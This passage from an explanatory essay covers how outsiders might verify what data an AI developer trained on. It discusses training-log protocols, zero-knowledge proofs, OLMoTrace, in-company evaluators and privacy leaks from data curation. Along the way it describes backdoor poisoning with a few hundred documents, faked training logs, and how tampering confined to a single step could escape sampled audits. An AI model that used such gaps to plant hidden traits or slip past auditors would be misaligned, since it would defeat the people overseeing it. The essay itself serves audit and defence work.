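The smallest addition in these tests was 5% of a segment. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents totaling about 420,000 tokens, which is less than 0.1% of one of these segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations.

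The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training text doesn't exist in advance. If the business training behind Claude Opus 4.7 consisted of tasks with rewards, the protocol could not have verified it. And the auditor starts from the dataset the developer used, so the developer could honestly pass every test even if someone had tampered with a filter earlier.

### What has improved since 2023

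Choi and colleagues built on earlier schemes for proving that a developer did the training it claims. According to *SciCheck* (2026), researchers later found ways to fake the logs in one such scheme with less computation than honest training takes. Choi and colleagues' protocol catches the published attacks of this kind, but it has a gap for added data that newer systems try to close.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training step, not only occasional checkpoints. For each step, it signs a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It then repeats a random sample of steps and compares the results. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the 2023 method could not reliably detect added data, while theirs detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time at the doses that earlier poisoning studies had found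 effective. The models tested had 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training was up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

The software repeated only 1% of the training steps, and the tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being checked, tampering in 460 steps has about a 1% chance (0.99⁴⁶⁰) of going undetected, but tampering in a single step has a 99% chance. This calculation doesn't settle whether a backdoor could survive after such brief exposure. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge the output of a disguised program running on its own machines.

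Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, because they let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. A developer could in theory prove how it trained a model without showing the data or the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about 188 days, and each step of a language model would probably take longer.

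Liang and colleagues therefore use an easier proof, in which the developer commits to a fixed model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what loss the model has on them. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor could use the proven losses in a membership test without seeing the model, but the proof covers only the finished model's performance, not the data used to train it.

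Other proposals would certify only selected facts about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes research on proving statistical properties of a dataset without revealing any examples. A developer could perhaps use such a proof to show what share of the mixture came from a given source while keeping the documents secret, but it would still have to prove that it trained on that dataset.

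Confidentiality is a problem for the 2023 protocol because the auditor receives the data, the code and the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the training in a data center that both sides trust. Individual chips could also save signed snapshots of their memory during training, which would make it much harder for a developer to invent checkpoints later. The report gives an estimate of one to five years for developing this kind of logging.

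### Matching answers to open data

Olmo 3 is the easiest case to check because Ai2 has published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders with enough computing power can repeat parts of the training. Publication alone doesn't prove that the data is complete, and using the data can still take work. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) thanks two people for helping to reconstruct the training data of earlier OLMo models.

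Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in April 2025, searches the trillions of tokens in a model's training data for passages that match part of the model's answer word for word. It selects the longest and most distinctive matches and, within seconds, displays the documents that contain them. A user can check whether a surprising claim appears in the data and on what kind of page.

A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, a search of its training data may find the same sentence on thousands of pages, and removing any one of them would almost certainly not change the answer. Even if none of those pages had been in the data, the model might have produced the sentence from other descriptions of France.

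The training data that caused an answer may also have no words in common with it, as when lists of numbers made a model prefer owls. Influence functions estimate which data caused an answer instead of matching words, but their results also need to be checked by retraining the model without that data. OLMoTrace can at least help researchers choose which documents to remove first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

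Most commercial developers won't publish their data, but some now let in outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun receiving this access.

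Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents the evaluators as people who can examine such material anyway. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require the researchers to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

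Amodei's wording is broad enough to include training data, though judging whether a training process is likely to produce a dangerous model is a different task from verifying a dataset. Six people can't read trillions of tokens, but they could check a sample of the logs, compare Anthropic's public summary with its internal records, or ask why it dropped a certain kind of training, as it did after Opus 4.7.

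SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could withdraw any power it has. METR has disclosed such ties, and says it works in a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. The criticism matters more for METR's conclusions than for facts that others can test. For example, if METR published the final hash of a training log, later auditors could use it without trusting METR's judgement of the data.

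In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Whether each can examine training data depends on the scope it agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire has already traced harmful compliance in an Olmo model to particular preference pairs. Assessors with access to post-training data could also screen it for hidden traits before OpenAI uses it.

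### Curation can leak private data

More openness about data selection can harm people whose data the developer never trained on. A hospital might use its private scans only to decide which public images a model should learn from. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that the resulting selection can reveal which private images guided it.

In one common method, each public image x gets a score for its similarity to the closest private image:

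s(x) = maxⱼ cos(φ(x), φ(tⱼ))

Here tⱼ are the private images, φ turns an image into a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. Suppose a public image has a published score of 0.83, and an attacker wants to know which of several candidate images were in the private set. If only candidate A has a similarity of 0.83 to the public image, A was probably in the set. A candidate with a similarity of 0.91 can't have been in the set, because the score would then be at least 0.91.

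Wahdany and colleagues tested this with 12.8 million public images and six sets of target images that stood in for private data. The attack often worked even when the attacker could see only which public images the method had selected, not their scores. Another selection method, TRAK, averages over all the private images. It leaked almost nothing about large private sets but was vulnerable with small ones, which are common in medicine.

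An attacker who sees only the finished model needs to add images to the public pool in advance. Wahdany and colleagues gave these images odd captions, such as "ratatouille", and designed each one so that the method would select it only if a particular private image was in the private set. If the model later associates the word "ratatouille" with the wrong things, that private image was probably in the set. The attack identified up to 21.4% of 100 private satellite images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. To save computing power, the researchers first confirmed that a model learns such captions, and then counted an attack as successful if the method had selected the planted image.

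Adding random noise to the selection, a technique called differential privacy, largely stopped the leak. In one test, the share of private images that an attacker could identify from the scores fell from 98.4% to 1.1%, about what guessing would achieve. Wahdany and colleagues do not establish how much this noise reduces the quality of the selected data.

The experiments used images, and a text classifier trained on many thousands of examples may leak less, as TRAK did with large sets. Still, if a developer used private chats to choose web pages, publishing its quality scores could reveal something about the chats, even if it truthfully said it had not trained on them. An auditor needs those scores and the discarded documents to detect altered filters. Giving them to the auditor in confidence would reduce the risk, but the developer would also need to protect the published dataset and the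 model, which can leak the same information.
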